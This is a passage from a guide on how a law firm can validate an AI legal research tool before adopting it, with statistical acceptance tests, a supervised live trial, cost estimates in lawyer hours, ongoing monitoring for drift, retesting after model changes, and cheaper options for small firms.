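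One lawyer labels each of the 300 answers for unsupported claims and omissions, and a second labels a random 100 without seeing the first lawyer's labels. If the second lawyer finds many errors that the first missed, the firm should have all 300 labelled twice.

A tool whose true error rate exceeds any one of the limits has at most a 5% chance of passing, since it would need a lucky result on that test. A good tool can also fail. If its true rates were 0.2% for invented authorities, 2% for unsupported claims and 5% for omissions, it would have about a 77% chance of passing all three tests, assuming they were independent.

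The sample is too small for the firm to approve the tool for each practice area separately. It contains only 50 property questions, so the upper limit for property would be 5.8% even if none of those answers had an unsupported claim. The firm can approve the tool for the three areas together if it expects the mix of questions to stay about the same, or it can pay for more property questions.

A tool that passes is then tried on live matters for eight weeks. The firm saves the tool's answers and the lawyers' finished memos, and a second lawyer rechecks a random sample of 150 pairs. The tool passes the trial if no more than eight of the finished memos contain an important error, which keeps the upper confidence limit on the rate of such memos below 10%. An invented authority in any finished memo stops the trial. If the firm also assigns some questions at random to ordinary research, it can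 measure how much time the tool saves.

The pairs also show which of the tool's errors the lawyers caught, which the test on past matters could not. The estimated catch rate will be rough. If the tool's answers contained 12 errors and the lawyers caught nine, the rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 95%. The firm could narrow the interval by planting errors in practice memos, though lawyers may read an exercise more carefully than routine work.

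The time estimates below are assumptions. An hour to label an answer is at the upper end of what Taranukhin and Shwartz expect for their proposed benchmark.

| Work | Lawyer hours |
|---|---|
| Agree on the permitted use and limits | 20 |
| List what 300 answers must contain, at 30 minutes each | 150 |
| Label 300 answers, at an hour each | 300 |
| Label 100 again and settle 20 disagreements | 110 |
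| Check 200 unmatched citations, at six minutes each | 20 |
| Recheck 150 pairs in the trial, at an hour each | 150 |
| Total | 750 |

If the tool saves 15 minutes per question after normal checking, the firm gains 1,250 hours a year and recovers the cost of the gate in about seven months. If it saves only five minutes, the firm needs nearly two years to recover the cost, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model by then.

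### Monitoring and retesting

After admitting the tool, the firm has a second lawyer recheck 25 randomly chosen answers a month, which takes about 300 hours a year. If the share of answers with an unsupported claim rises from 2% to 6%, the firm would expect to find about nine such answers in six months instead of three. If it suspends the tool when at least seven of the last 150 answers have an unsupported claim, it would detect the rise about 80% of the time. If the share had stayed at 2%, about 3% of such checks would give a false alarm.

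The firm could spend six months using a tool that has got worse, so it also needs a quicker test. Commey recommends a fixed set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change, and favors continuous evaluation over a single gate. The two approaches work well together because the firm can use a gate to decide whether to admit a tool and continuous checks to decide whether to keep it.

The fixed set should grow as lawyers find new failures. The automated release gate's set grew this way from 59 to 133 tests. The firm should keep these cases separate from its random sample so they do not distort the estimated error rate.

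A new model needs a full retest. The firm can reuse its lists of what the answers must contain, after updating them for changes in the law, but lawyers have to label the new answers. At the rates above, each retest takes 430 hours. Two model changes a year would take 860 hours and monitoring another 300, which is almost all of the 1,250 hours the tool saves. The firm therefore has a strong reason to ask for a contract that fixes the model and its settings for a year and requires notice of any change.

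To shorten the retest, the firm could run the old and new versions on the same questions and have lawyers label only the answers whose conclusions or authorities changed. If 100 of the 300 changed, the first round of labelling would take 100 hours instead of 300, but the firm could miss new errors in the other 200. Until the new version passes, the firm should keep using the old one or return to the rules of the supervised trial.

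### What a small firm can do

A firm with three lawyers cannot spend 750 hours on a gate. Commey suggests 100 examples as a practical minimum for an early-stage system, and more where the risk is higher. Preparing and labelling 100 answers would take about 150 hours at the rates above. If none had an error, the upper limit on the error rate would be just under 3%, too high to show that the system meets a 1% limit on invented authorities.

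A test of 30 questions would take about 45 hours. Even a perfect score wouldn't justify trusting a tool, because the upper limit on its error rate would still be 9.5%. But the test can detect a bad tool, since one that gets 10% of answers wrong has a 96% chance of making at least one error in 30 questions. A small firm that approves a tool after such a test has to rely on its own checking. It should use the tool only in areas its lawyers know well, look up every citation in a free database and read every authority before relying on it.

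Ten small firms with similar practices could also share the work, each labeling 30 answers to reach the 300 that the larger firm used. A bar association might choose the questions and train the lawyers who label the answers. The firms would all need to use the same version of the product with the same settings.
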